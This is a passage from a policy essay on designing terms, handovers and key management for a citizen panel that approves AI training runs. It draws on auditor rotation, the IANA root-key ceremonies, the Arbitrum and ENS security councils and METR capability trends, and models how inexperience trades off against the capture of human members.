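A panel can guard against phishing without waiting for the result. If each of 12 members has a 5% chance of falling for a particular message, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Requiring eight signatures means that one deceived member can't approve a run alone. This protection is weaker if most of the panel could fall for the same message, which is more likely when members all had the same training and trust the same member of staff. Members should therefore confirm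 each approval in person or through a separate channel, regardless of how long they have served.

### Reducing early mistakes

The simplest help for a new member is access to the person they are replacing. When GAO asked accounting firms what would reduce the risks after a change of auditor, they generally saw more value in better access to the previous team and its records than in extra checks. On a compute panel, the outgoing member could explain which promises a company had broken, which tests had caused arguments and which questions were never properly answered.

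Too much contact between outgoing and incoming members could remove the benefit of a fresh view. CUHK Business School reports concerns that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors make rotation less effective in China. A new member should therefore read a few old files and write down any doubts before meeting their predecessor. The outgoing member should not choose the new member or become their permanent adviser.

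Written files last longer than a predecessor's memory and are easier for others to check, but they can also pass on mistakes. If a file contains a false description, as the prosecutor's report in the Ozawa case did, a new member may begin by learning it. Each file should keep the company's original evidence alongside the staff summary and state which facts someone outside the company has checked. It should also include the arguments of outvoted members, because a successor who reads only the winning side will find it harder to notice what the panel overlooked.

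New members also need time before their first important decision. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* looked at companies in their first year with a new auditor. If the auditor started before the end of the company's third financial quarter, audit quality was no lower than at companies that had kept the same auditor. Companies that changed auditors later were more likely to publish incorrect accounts. Some of them may have changed late because they had argued with the previous auditor, so the lack of time may explain only part of the difference. A citizen would probably need more time to prepare than an accountant who starts with at least three months left in the year.

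A panel could provide this through a supervised first period. For three months, the new member would read every file and record a practice vote, while the outgoing member kept the real vote and the signing credential. An experienced mentor would then go through the new member's reasons with them. This would add an eighth to the service of someone with a two-year term, and no seat would ever have two voting members. But an outsider who learns the new member's name would have three more months to approach them, so the panel should keep the names of practising members secret where it can and apply the rules on gifts and job offers from the first day of practice.

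The mentors also need to be independent. EU law bars people from inspecting an audit firm until at least three years after they stopped working for it. A panel could apply the same rule to mentors and inspectors who used to work for an AI company.

Outside inspection can also replace some rotation. American law exempts accounting firms from the partner limits if they have fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners, since small firms may not have another partner to take over. In return, the audit regulator must review each affected audit at least once every three years. A compute panel could make a similar exception for a technical adviser with a rare skill, as long as an inspector regularly checked that person's advice.

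All this makes handovers expensive, but the cost is small compared with what is at stake. GAO estimated that a compulsory change of auditor could raise a company's audit-related costs by 43% to 128% in the first year, but audit fees averaged about 0.04% of operating costs at the large companies it examined. If preparing a new keyholder cost an extra $100,000, replacing six a year would add $600,000, less than 0.2% of the price of one $336 million training run.

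## Holders of cryptographic keys: the internet root and blockchain councils

A departing keyholder has to hand over a key as well as files, and for a while it may be unclear whose key still works. Three groups already make such handovers with real cryptographic keys: the volunteers who help guard the internet's root directory, and the security councils of two blockchain organisations, Arbitrum and ENS. Their experience is more useful for understanding what happens when one keyholder replaces another than for judging how quickly a citizen drawn by lot would learn, because nearly all of them are selected or elected specialists.

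### The internet's root key

A browser that looks up a name such as example.org relies on a directory called the root, which points to the directories for endings such as .org. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. IANA, the body that manages the root, keeps this key in secure devices at two sites, one on each coast of the United States. It brings in outside volunteers when it uses the key, so that the public does not have to rely on IANA's own account of whether it followed the rules. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bars anyone from the organisations that run the root from serving as a volunteer.

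Fourteen of the volunteers are cryptographic officers, seven for each site. Each officer keeps the key to one of the site's safe deposit boxes, where IANA stores the smart cards that unlock the device. Officers travel to one or two ceremonies a year. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, a typical ceremony lasts three to four hours, and IANA calls more than three officers to each in case somebody's flight is late. Another seven volunteers hold recovery shares, smart cards that could unlock a backup of the root key after a disaster. They rarely travel but must be ready to at short notice.

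Officers have no fixed term. IANA may retire them after five years, but it replaces at most one officer this way per scheduled ceremony, to limit disruption and let officers pass on what they know. If an officer resigns, IANA uses the ceremony to replace that officer instead. IANA retires the longest-serving officer first or, if two have served equally long, the one who has attended fewer ceremonies. At four ceremonies a year, replacing all 14 officers this way would take three and a half years. An officer who resigns must stay on until IANA has inducted a replacement at a ceremony. Retired officers can join the reserve list and return later, so there is no cooling-off rule.

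Ten of the 14 officers appointed in 2010 served for about 12 years or more, according to the dates in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Eleven of the 14 current officers joined between 2022 and 2025. In 2025 Lodrina Cherne, Amante Morales Alvaran and Siren Hofvander replaced three people who had served since 2010. Subramanian Moonesamy, another of the 2010 officers, is still serving, so officers may retire at the five-year mark but don't have to.

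The recovery share holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010. They act only in an emergency, so they have little to learn or pass on. A greater risk is that a card disappears from a bank vault unnoticed. IANA therefore checks the shares every year, usually by asking each holder for a photograph of the card with a secret phrase. If more than one share is missing, IANA starts planning to split the recovery key again.

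Long service is less dangerous at the internet root than it would be on a compute panel. The root's officers make no decisions that a company would pay to influence, and the key they take home opens a box inside a guarded building. Their long tenures are therefore weak evidence that a keyholder with a valuable vote could safely serve for ten years.

The officer's job might suit a citizen drawn by lot. IANA says strong technical knowledge is not the main factor in choosing officers. It lists integrity first, though it also wants people who know how the internet's naming system works. A compute panel could ask citizens to unlock the signing device in person and confirm that staff followed the procedure, even if other people decided on each run. Citizens could learn that role in a few rehearsals.

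### Arbitrum's twelve-member council

Members of a blockchain council have more power. A blockchain is a shared record, usually of who owns which digital coins, that many computers maintain together. Arbitrum is a network built on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Holders of its ARB tokens vote on its rules as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Changing the rules by vote takes at least 42 days, which is too slow in an emergency, so the voters also elect a Security Council of 12 members. Under the Arbitrum Foundation's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, nine of the 12 can change the network's software immediately in an emergency, or after a delay for routine work. According to *26 May, 2026* (2026), a roundup of Arbitrum votes, the council froze 30,765.67 units of Ethereum's currency after a recent exploit.

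Every action needs nine signatures, so any four members can block one. The constitution therefore advises against electing more than three people from the same organisation.

The council has two cohorts of six. Until August 2026, members served one-year terms, and an election every six months filled one cohort's seats. Members could stand again, so many stayed longer than a year. BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026) reports that Michael Lewellen, already a member, received the most votes in the March 2026 election. Each election takes seven weeks from the first nominations to the last votes, so with two a year, Arbitrum was holding an election more than a quarter of the time.

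The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, proposed two-year terms in August 2025 in *[Constitutional] AIP* (Arbitrum Improvement Proposal). Its main aim was to reduce fatigue among voters, who had to assess new candidates every six months, and among candidates, who had to campaign. Interest seemed to be falling. According to figures voters quoted in the discussion, 41 people stood in September 2023 but only 22 in the latest election before the proposal. Fatigue may not be the only cause, since some voters thought the job paid too little to attract good candidates.

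During the debate on *[Constitutional] AIP*, a sitting council member gave another reason. In that member's experience on other security councils, people who had served together longer worked together more effectively. The member was not a disinterested source, however, because they also supported extending their own term.

A citizen panel would have no elections, so most of the argument about fatigue would not apply. Each changeover would still require background checks, new credentials and training for newcomers. The panel would also lose any benefit of members having worked together, though nobody in the Arbitrum debate offered a measure of that benefit.

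### The shortcut for sitting members

The 2025 proposal would also have made it easier for members to stay on the council. Candidates must first win pledged votes worth 0.2% of the eligible tokens, a threshold the proposal would have cut to 0.1%. Sitting members who stood again would have gone straight to the main ballot.

Supporters pointed out that the voters had already vetted these people. They also thought the shortcut could help new candidates qualify by freeing up votes that would otherwise have gone to familiar names. Opponents replied that support from an earlier election was no substitute for fresh support, especially if elections became less frequent. The Foundation accepted this and dropped the shortcut from *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the revised proposal it published in July.

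Even when members are chosen by lottery, vetting could give former members an advantage like the one sitting candidates have in an election. If they could skip the background check because they had already passed one, they would be easier to seat than anyone else, and officials in a hurry would have a reason to prefer them. A panel that lets people serve more than once should therefore repeat the check each time.

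The binding vote passed in August 2026, as the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council* confirms. Members elected in March 2026 will serve for two years, and those elected in September 2025 for 18 months. The next election will be in March 2027, so no election was due in September 2026.

The voters had thus lengthened the terms of people already in office. All the sitting members had agreed to a possible extension when they stood for election, and one abstained from the preliminary vote because of the conflict of interest. In 2025, a group of voters had asked for a stricter rule that any change apply only to the next cohort and come with at least 90 days' notice. The vote to extend terms took place only about a month before the election it cancelled.

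Two-year terms halve the number of changeovers, but six new members can still join at once, and four are enough to block a decision.

Some voters worried that they would pay less attention to the council if they elected it less often. One said that the guide for judging candidates was already two years out of date. Others wanted the council to report every quarter. Entropy Advisors, which votes on behalf of other token holders, opposed this because details of the members' routines and keys would help attackers. The council must already publish a report after each emergency action. A compute panel could also explain its decisions afterwards while keeping its security routines private.

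### Changing a key

A keyholder may need a new key while still in office, perhaps because a device has broken or no longer seems secure. Arbitrum used to make this difficult because candidates could not change their key after registering for an election. Some winners therefore started with a weaker arrangement until nine council members signed the change.

Under the new rules, candidates can change their key until three days before the end of the background checks. Members can request a change at any time, but the new key takes effect only after 18 days. During that time, the Foundation and the council can check that the request is genuine and veto it if it isn't. One council member also wanted to require seven of the 12 members to confirm that the same person controlled the old and new keys.

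The delay makes it harder for someone who has taken over a member's account to install their own key. It helps less when a key has already been stolen, because the stolen key presumably works until the new one replaces it. In 2025 some voters asked for a way to suspend a suspect key and for a public emergency plan. The Foundation replied that the council has emergency procedures but does not publish them.

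A compute panel could cancel credentials quickly and issue them slowly. Suspending a credential would have the same effect as an empty seat, which is better than leaving a stolen credential active for 18 days. But a company could try to weaken the panel by making false reports about members, so an independent security officer should have to confirm each suspension within a day or two.

Longer terms give a key more time to go missing unnoticed. One voter pointed out that Optimism, a similar network, makes its council members prove about every three months that they still control their keys. Arbitrum relies on private drills. Compute keyholders who sign four approvals a year would prove they still control their keys by signing, but the panel would have to test its reserve keyholders separately.

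### ENS and a veto with an expiry date

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) gives readable names to addresses on Ethereum. Its token holders vote on spending and software through the ENS DAO, and each approved proposal takes effect after a two-day wait. In 2024 the DAO gave an eight-member Security Council the power to cancel malicious proposals during that wait. The treasury was growing while a shrinking share of tokens took part in votes, so an attacker might have been able to buy control for less than the treasury was worth. To avoid making the council permanent, the DAO included a function that anyone could trigger from 24 July 2026 to remove its veto.

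The danger remained in July 2026, when a malicious proposal drained an estimated $20 million from another organisation, BonkDAO, according to ENS (2026).

The renewal plan kept seven of the council's eight members, replaced one who had become inactive, and passed a non-binding vote in June. But ENS was also arguing over a proposal to give more power to the ENS Foundation, its legal body. One council member had said he would veto that proposal unless it won wide support from voters outside ENS Labs, the company that develops the service. In the discussion of *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council* (2026), ENS co-founder Nick Johnson objected that the council existed to stop attacks and should not block a legitimate proposal because its members disliked it.

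The renewal failed in the binding vote, which ended on 6 July. ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026) records 3.86 million votes against and 1.14 million in favour. Johnson voted against, and The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026) estimates that he controls about 3.26 million votes. If he cast all of them, the remaining votes favoured renewal by nearly two to one.

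ENS then had less than three weeks to replace the council. Hours after the vote, Katherine Wu, an ENS Labs executive, posted a plan to elect a new one. Under the rules set out by katherine.eth (2026), in *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*, the winners had 48 hours to sign an agreement with the Foundation and also had to pass background checks. If a winner failed to qualify, the next candidate in the ranking took the seat. Johnson was among the eight winners.

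Voting on the final step ran from 13 to 20 July, and the proposal passed. One voter complained that it had been on the forum for less than 12 hours before voting opened. Johnson answered that it only carried out the election result and had to finish before the old council expired. Since approved proposals wait two days, the old and new councils can have overlapped for at most about three days. The new council needs five of eight signatures to cancel a proposal, where the old one needed four, and its term ends on 16 July 2028.

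In August the token holders approved the disputed plan for the Foundation. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that the Foundation gained administrative control of the endowment, with some conditions. Critics in *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council* had warned that the new rules would make it much harder for the council to stop such a plan. People who saw the plan as an ordinary policy decision thought the council should never have had the power to stop it.

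The expiry date worked as intended, because the council could not keep its power without a new vote. It also gave the largest voter a way to remove a body meant to protect ENS from large voters. One participant in the renewal debate called the council "pretty toothless" for this reason. Reappointment creates a similar problem for individual members, such as Anthropic trustees, whose colleagues decide whether they can stay, but the ENS vote put all eight council seats at risk at once.

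If runs could start without approval whenever a compute panel's authority lapsed, a company that wanted less scrutiny would only have to delay the renewal of that authority. If no run could start during a lapse, a competitor or an opponent of AI would have a reason to delay it. It would therefore be safer for the members' terms to expire while the panel's authority continued.

IANA and Arbitrum avoid gaps by keeping outgoing members in place until their replacements are ready. Under the same rule, an official who likes the panel's current members could keep them by delaying the next lottery. The panel could limit such extensions to 60 days and then fill the seats with reserves drawn in the previous lottery.

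Four members of the old ENS council were enough to use its veto, but no four lived under the same jurisdiction, so no single government could force them to use it. A national compute panel cannot copy this protection because all its members would be subject to the same government.

### New members or the handover

In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, days after the membership of its security council changed. The thieves had deceived people whose signatures protected the platform, and kept their access despite the change in membership.

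The timing suggests that new members may have been easier to fool, but inexperience does not fully explain the theft. If the new members had been the only weakness, the change in membership should at least have cut off any access the thieves already had. It did not, which suggests that the handover itself was also a weakness.

Both weaknesses may also have contributed, because a handover makes strange requests look normal. Even an experienced keyholder expects messages during a handover that should arouse suspicion at other times, such as requests to install software, confirm a new colleague or sign an unfamiliar form. New members are at a further disadvantage because they haven't yet seen which requests are normal outside a handover.

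One theft is not enough to estimate how often handovers go wrong. Arbitrum has held six council elections since 2023, and IANA has replaced 19 root keyholders since 2010, with no publicly known theft as a result. This record is only mildly reassuring, because even if all 25 changes carried the same risk, it would be consistent with a risk of up to about 11% per change, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a panel with six handovers a year would have about an even chance of a serious failure each year.

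Longer terms would help whether the main weakness was new members or the handover itself, because there would be fewer of both. A 12-seat panel needs 12 replacements a year with one-year terms, six with two-year terms and three with four-year terms. Training would help mainly if new members were the problem. If the handover was the problem, the panel would also need a safer way to change members.

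The organisations differ in how many people they replace at once.

| Keyholders | Seats | Length of service | Usual size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root officers | 14 | No fixed term; IANA may retire them after five years | One per ceremony, for tenure |
| Root recovery share holders | 7 | No limit | One, when somebody leaves |
| Arbitrum Security Council | 12 | Two years since August 2026, renewable | Six |
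| ENS Security Council | 8 | Two years | All eight in 2026 |

Replacing one person at a time leaves experienced colleagues who may notice something odd. It also creates more handover dates, on each of which an outsider can pass off a strange request as part of the change. Replacing several people together creates fewer dates, and the panel can plan for them.

Whether old and new members should overlap depends on what their signatures do. At ENS, signatures can only stop a proposal, so a gap between councils would have been dangerous and an overlap did little harm. A compute panel's signatures start a training run, so a departing keyholder's credential should stop working before the successor's starts. A gap would delay companies but would not let a dangerous run start, whereas two panels with working credentials would give an outsider two groups to corrupt.

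The panel could stop all approvals for a day at each handover. Staff would cancel every existing credential and unfinished approval, then issue new credentials to all 12 members in person. Continuing members would need new ones too, because an outsider may already have gained access to their old ones. Companies would know the date months ahead, so a one-day pause should disrupt them little.

Training alone is unlikely to protect citizens from deception. The Arbitrum Foundation expects its council to need expert-level technical skill, and ENS required candidates to have experience in its governance or in a relevant profession such as security or law. Citizens drawn by lot would usually have neither the skill nor the experience, so their safety should depend less on their recognising false requests.

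The internet root's officers have to travel to a guarded site and use their keys in front of other people, while a typical blockchain signer can approve a request from home. Citizen keyholders who have a week to read a request could also travel to sign it. An outsider who deceived eight of them by message would still have to get all eight into the room, where they could compare what they had heard. Keyholders could still sign remotely for emergency orders to stop a run, because eight people may not be able to reach the site in time.

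## Term lengths worked out for a twelve-seat panel

A compute panel can't simply copy the term of any office in the earlier cases, because each had different work and protections. A short calculation can still show how inexperience and capture trade off. The example panel has 12 seats, and eight members must approve a run, so five refusals block it. All the inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured how long a citizen keyholder takes to learn the job or how often outsiders capture one. The results are therefore better for comparing terms than for choosing an exact number of months.

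### Members who are still learning

Let T be the term and L the learning period, both in months. Each seat has a learner in it for L months out of every T, so the average share of the panel still learning is

L / T.

With a three-month learning period, that is 25% of the panel for one-year terms and 12.5% for two-year terms.

Staggering doesn't change this average, because members spend the same share of their term learning regardless of when they join, but it lowers the peak number of learners. If all 12 members join on the same day for two years, the panel has 12 learners for three months and none for the next 21. If they join in three cohorts of four, eight months apart, it has four learners for nine months out of 24 and none for the other 15.

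Three months may be optimistic. Frazier would brief members of his AI council for that long before their two-year terms, but most of the accounting firms that answered the American survey thought a new auditor needed at least two to three years to know a client.

### Cohorts that cannot decide alone

Newcomers should not be able to settle a request by themselves. Approving a run takes eight votes and blocking one takes five, so at most four members can be learning at any time. Replacing a third of the panel at a time, as Ostbelgien originally did with its council, would keep to this limit. Cohorts of six, like Arbitrum's two, would exceed it and let newcomers block a run.

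For any threshold above half the seats, blocking is the tighter limit, and the largest safe cohort is n − k, the number of seats minus the threshold. Raising the threshold from eight to ten would therefore reduce the largest safe cohort from four members to two.

Small cohorts are not enough if their learning periods overlap. Suppose the panel has three cohorts of four, one-year terms and a six-month learning period. A new cohort joins every four months, when the previous one still has two months left to learn. For two months in every four, eight members are therefore still learning, and they can approve a run without the vote of any experienced member.

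The panel can avoid the overlap by starting cohorts at least L months apart, where L is the length of the learning period. With three cohorts, the term T must then be at least 3L, which is nine months for a three-month learning period and 18 months for a six-month one. With a shorter term, any schedule would have more than four members learning at some point, because the average number of learners is 12L / T, which is above four whenever T is less than 3L.

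Cohorts of three need a longer term than cohorts of four. If two cohorts of three overlapped while learning, the panel would have six learners at once, which is too many. The four cohorts therefore have to learn one at a time, which requires a term of at least 4L. Cohorts of two can learn in overlapping pairs, so their minimum term is 3L, the same as for cohorts of four.

### Adding capture

Now suppose that outsiders capture each honest member at a constant rate c per month, and that a captured member stays captured until they leave. After t months the chance that a member is captured is roughly ct. It rises from zero on the first day to about cT on the last, so the average share of the panel under outside influence is about

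cT / 2.

This approximation holds only while cT is small, because nobody can capture the same member twice. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−cT)) / (cT). At 1% a month, the approximation gives 12% for two-year terms and the exact formula gives 11%. For five-year terms, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula gives 25%.

Even a capture rate of 1% a month is pessimistic. At that rate, outsiders would capture about 21% of members by the end of a two-year term, and at 3% a month they would capture about half.

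In this calculation, shorter terms make each capture shorter, since a capture lasts half the term on average, but they do not reduce the number of captures. With a 1% monthly chance of capture per seat, twelve seats produce roughly 1.4 captures a year whether members serve for one year or two.

### The best term

If a learner and a captured member do equal harm, the panel should make the sum of the two shares as small as possible:

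L / T + cT / 2.

Adding a month to the term reduces the learning share by about L / T² and increases the captured share by c / 2. The sum is smallest when these are equal, which gives

T = √(2L / c).

With a three-month learning period, the best term is about 24 months if the capture rate is 1% a month and about 14 months if it is 3%. These figures come from an approximation that overstates capture, so the exact capture formula gives slightly longer terms of 27 and 17 months.

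The square root makes the best term less sensitive to bad guesses. Doubling the learning period to six months lengthens the best term from 24 months to 35. But a tenfold error in the capture rate matters a great deal, since a rate of 0.1% a month gives a best term of more than six years.

At 1% a month, any term between 18 and 36 months keeps the sum within two percentage points of its minimum, so the choice does not have to be precise. The sum rises faster when the term is too short than when it is too long. Halving the best term raises the sum as much as doubling it, so if the best term is 24 months, a term 12 months too short is as bad as one 24 months too long.

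Handovers also bring other burdens, such as training, background checks and the risk of credential theft. Any burden that occurs once per replacement works like extra learning time. If each handover does as much harm as one more month of inexperience, L becomes four and the best term rises to about 28 months.

This also helps with Frazier's plan to train members before they take office. If the training worked perfectly, no voting member would still be learning, and the formula would give the shortest term possible. If each handover also used up a month, it would give about 14 months. Good training is therefore a reason for shorter terms, provided the panel can protect trainees from outsiders while they train.

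### Unequal harm

Learners and captured members probably do not do equal harm. A learner can be misled on any request but has no wish to approve a bad one. A captured member may vote honestly on most requests and dishonestly on the one that matters. If w is the harm a learner does compared with a captured member, the best term becomes

T = √(2Lw / c).

If a captured member does four times as much harm as a learner, w is a quarter and the best term falls from 24 months to 12. If a learner does twice as much harm as a captured member, the best term rises from 24 months to 35.

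The case for giving capture more weight is that captured members can work together. Suppose a panel has three cohorts and a capture rate of 1% a month, and one outsider is behind every capture. Lengthening terms from two years to five makes the average captured share a little more than twice as large, but it raises the chance that the outsider controls five seats, enough to block any run, from about 0.6% to roughly 15%. The average is a poor guide to this risk because captured members usually cannot decide anything until there are five of them.

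Learners can also make mistakes together, such as by all trusting the same misleading summary. An outsider could exploit this while also capturing longer-serving members. Just after a changeover on the two-year panel, the eight continuing members have served for 8 or 16 months, and there is about a 62% chance that the outsider has captured at least one of them. If the outsider also misleads all four newcomers into refusing, these five members can block a run.

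With four cohorts of three, the same plan would require two captured members among the nine who continue, and the chance of that is about 27%. Cohorts of four meet the rule with no margin, so cohorts of three are safer when the term is long enough to keep the cohorts apart.

### When the capture rate changes

The capture rate may rise as members become familiar to the people who want to influence them. If it starts at 1% a month and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, the best term falls from 24 months to about 17.

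A rising rate does not always favour a shorter term, because the best length depends on how dangerous the first months are. If the rate starts at zero and climbs steadily to 1% by the 24th month, the best term is about 28 months. A shorter term would only replace safe months with time spent learning. In the Italian auction data, harm grew steadily with a mayor's time in office, which fits a constant rate better than a rising one, although mayors and builders are only distantly comparable to a citizen panel and those who might influence it.

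The rate may also depend on the length of the term, since outsiders have more reason to bribe a member with years left to serve. If the monthly rate were proportional to the term, at 1% for two-year terms and 2.5% for five-year terms, the best term would be about 19 months.

Good detection, by contrast, favors longer terms. If inspectors find and remove a captured member after D months on average, the captured share stops growing once members have served for much longer than D, while the learning share keeps falling as terms get longer. By the same approximation, if D is below √(L / c), the panel does better with every extension, so there is no best term. That threshold is about 17 months at a capture rate of 1% and ten months at 3%.

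This result depends on inspectors finding nearly everyone. A panel could calculate D from the cases it discovers and miss members who were never caught, so a low D would be a poor reason to abolish terms. The result does suggest that spending on detection could allow longer service.

### How fast experience expires

The calculations so far assume, unrealistically for AI, that a member who has learned the job knows it until they leave. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model METR had tested, at about five hours.

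*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A keyholder who joined in January and relied on the five-hour figure would have been wrong by a factor of about eight before the year ended, although part of the difference may come from changes in the tests.

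Eightfold growth a year is also what a four-month doubling time implies, since a year contains three doublings. The estimates vary a good deal.

| Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026, data since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026, data since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, data since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
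| METR's November update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's data showed no slowdown as of November.

Even specialists struggle to keep up. A METR researcher published forecasts in January 2026. About a month later, the same researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already looked "much too conservative". The older trend would have put the leading models at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, about half what METR reported in November.

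Task length also overstates how quickly AI is improving at ordinary work. METR's tests mostly use well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal company data to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for problems such as ambiguous instructions. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times higher, and OpenAI's real task length had grown much more slowly since June.

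Agents' performance on real work has still changed enough to make a keyholder's knowledge out of date within a one-year term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

AI progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams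 Building AI*, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Citizens could not repeat that work for every request. To keep its keyholders up to date, the panel will need a legal right to see unredacted findings and someone independent to explain them.

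### What lasts

Some of a member's knowledge goes out of date much more slowly. How the panel votes, how to ask for more trials, how to recognise an evasive answer and how well a company has kept its promises will all be much the same after two years.

A good question can stay useful after its first answer is out of date. In January, for example, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November tests were estimates too, so a member who had learned to ask "Did anyone measure that?" could have usefully asked it both times.

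Knowing where a measurement fails stays useful longer than knowing the latest score. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. A keyholder who understands confidence intervals will be less impressed by a company that quotes only the estimate.

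The same caution applies to the kind of task. In November METR asked models to design tests that its staff could use in research, and according to Faisal none of the designs was good enough. A company that reports excellent results on checkable tasks may therefore have shown little about a model's judgement. That could change within a member's term, but members would still need to ask which kind of task a company tested.

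Knowledge of the hardware stays current even longer, because new on-chip controls would take years to develop and spread. A member who understands how the panel enforces its decisions would probably not need to relearn it during a two-year term.

Rules that contain a fixed number go out of date faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and one proposal Ansari describes would raise that threshold to 10^26. If training runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will grow tenfold in about 20 months, which would cancel out the increase before a two-year term ended.

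### What expiry does to the best term

Suppose half of what a member learns lasts, while the other half loses half its value every 12 months and the panel does nothing to update it. If the lost knowledge counts as partial inexperience, the best term falls from 27 months to about 15, given a three-month learning period and a capture rate of 1% a month. Both figures use the exact capture formula.

If the perishable half loses value faster, halving every four months, the best term is about 12 months. Four months matches the doubling time of task length, but there is no reason the two should be equal, since a model that handles tasks eight times as long does not make seven-eighths of a keyholder's knowledge useless.

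A sensible panel would retrain its members instead of waiting to replace them. Suppose the three months of learning are two months on procedure and questioning and one month on what current models can do, and every member repeats the month on current models once a year. Each member then spends that month a year on training whatever the term length, and only the time spent on the other two months depends on how often the panel replaces people. With L equal to two, the best term is 20 months.

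AI progress therefore reduces the value of long service in both versions, though by less than the eightfold figure might suggest. It could instead increase that value if new members have more to learn. If the lasting part of the learning period grew from two months to four, the best term would rise from 20 months to 28.

The content of the yearly course also matters. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which its November model beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A course built around GPT-6 Astra's strengths would have needed rewriting after that release, unlike one that taught members to compare any two models.

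### Five terms compared

The table uses a three-month learning period and the exact capture formula. Each total is the share of members still learning plus the share captured, so lower is better. A member who is both new and captured counts twice. The last column shows the version in which half of a member's knowledge expires and nobody updates it.

| Term | Handovers a year | Share learning | Share captured at 1% a month | Total at 1% | Total at 3% | Total at 1% if knowledge expires |
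|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 50% | 3% | 53% | 58% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12 | 25% | 6% | 31% | 41% | 39% |
| 18 months | 8 | 17% | 8% | 25% | 39% | 39% |
| 24 months | 6 | 12.5% | 11% | 24% | 41% | 42% |
| 60 months | 2.4 | 5% | 25% | 30% | 59% | 63% |

Six-month terms do badly on every measure. They also break the cohort rule, because the three cohorts would join only two months apart and, half the time, eight of the twelve members would still be learning. The panel would replace a member every two weeks on average, so an outsider would nearly always have a recent handover to exploit.

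Five-year terms look tolerable only if capture is rare and knowledge lasts. They need few handovers, but at a capture rate of 3% a month, more than half the panel would be captured on average. Their total also rises most when knowledge expires. Task length would grow about 33,000-fold during a single term if it doubled every four months, and about 380-fold if it doubled every seven. Neither extrapolation is very reliable over five years, but the gap between them shows how little a panel could predict about what its members will be judging by the end of their terms.

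The totals for 12, 18 and 24 months are so close that a small additional harm can change their order. In the last column, 12 and 18 months are tied. If each handover does as much harm as an extra month of inexperience, the totals become 47% for 12 months, 45% for 18 and 46% for 24.

An 18-month term also works better than a one-year term if citizens take longer to learn the job than estimated. If they need six months, a panel with one-year terms would regularly have eight learners, while one with 18-month terms and three cohorts would still have only four. If they need three months and the panel receives four large requests a year, an 18-month member would judge about five large requests after the learning period, compared with three for a one-year member and seven for a two-year member.
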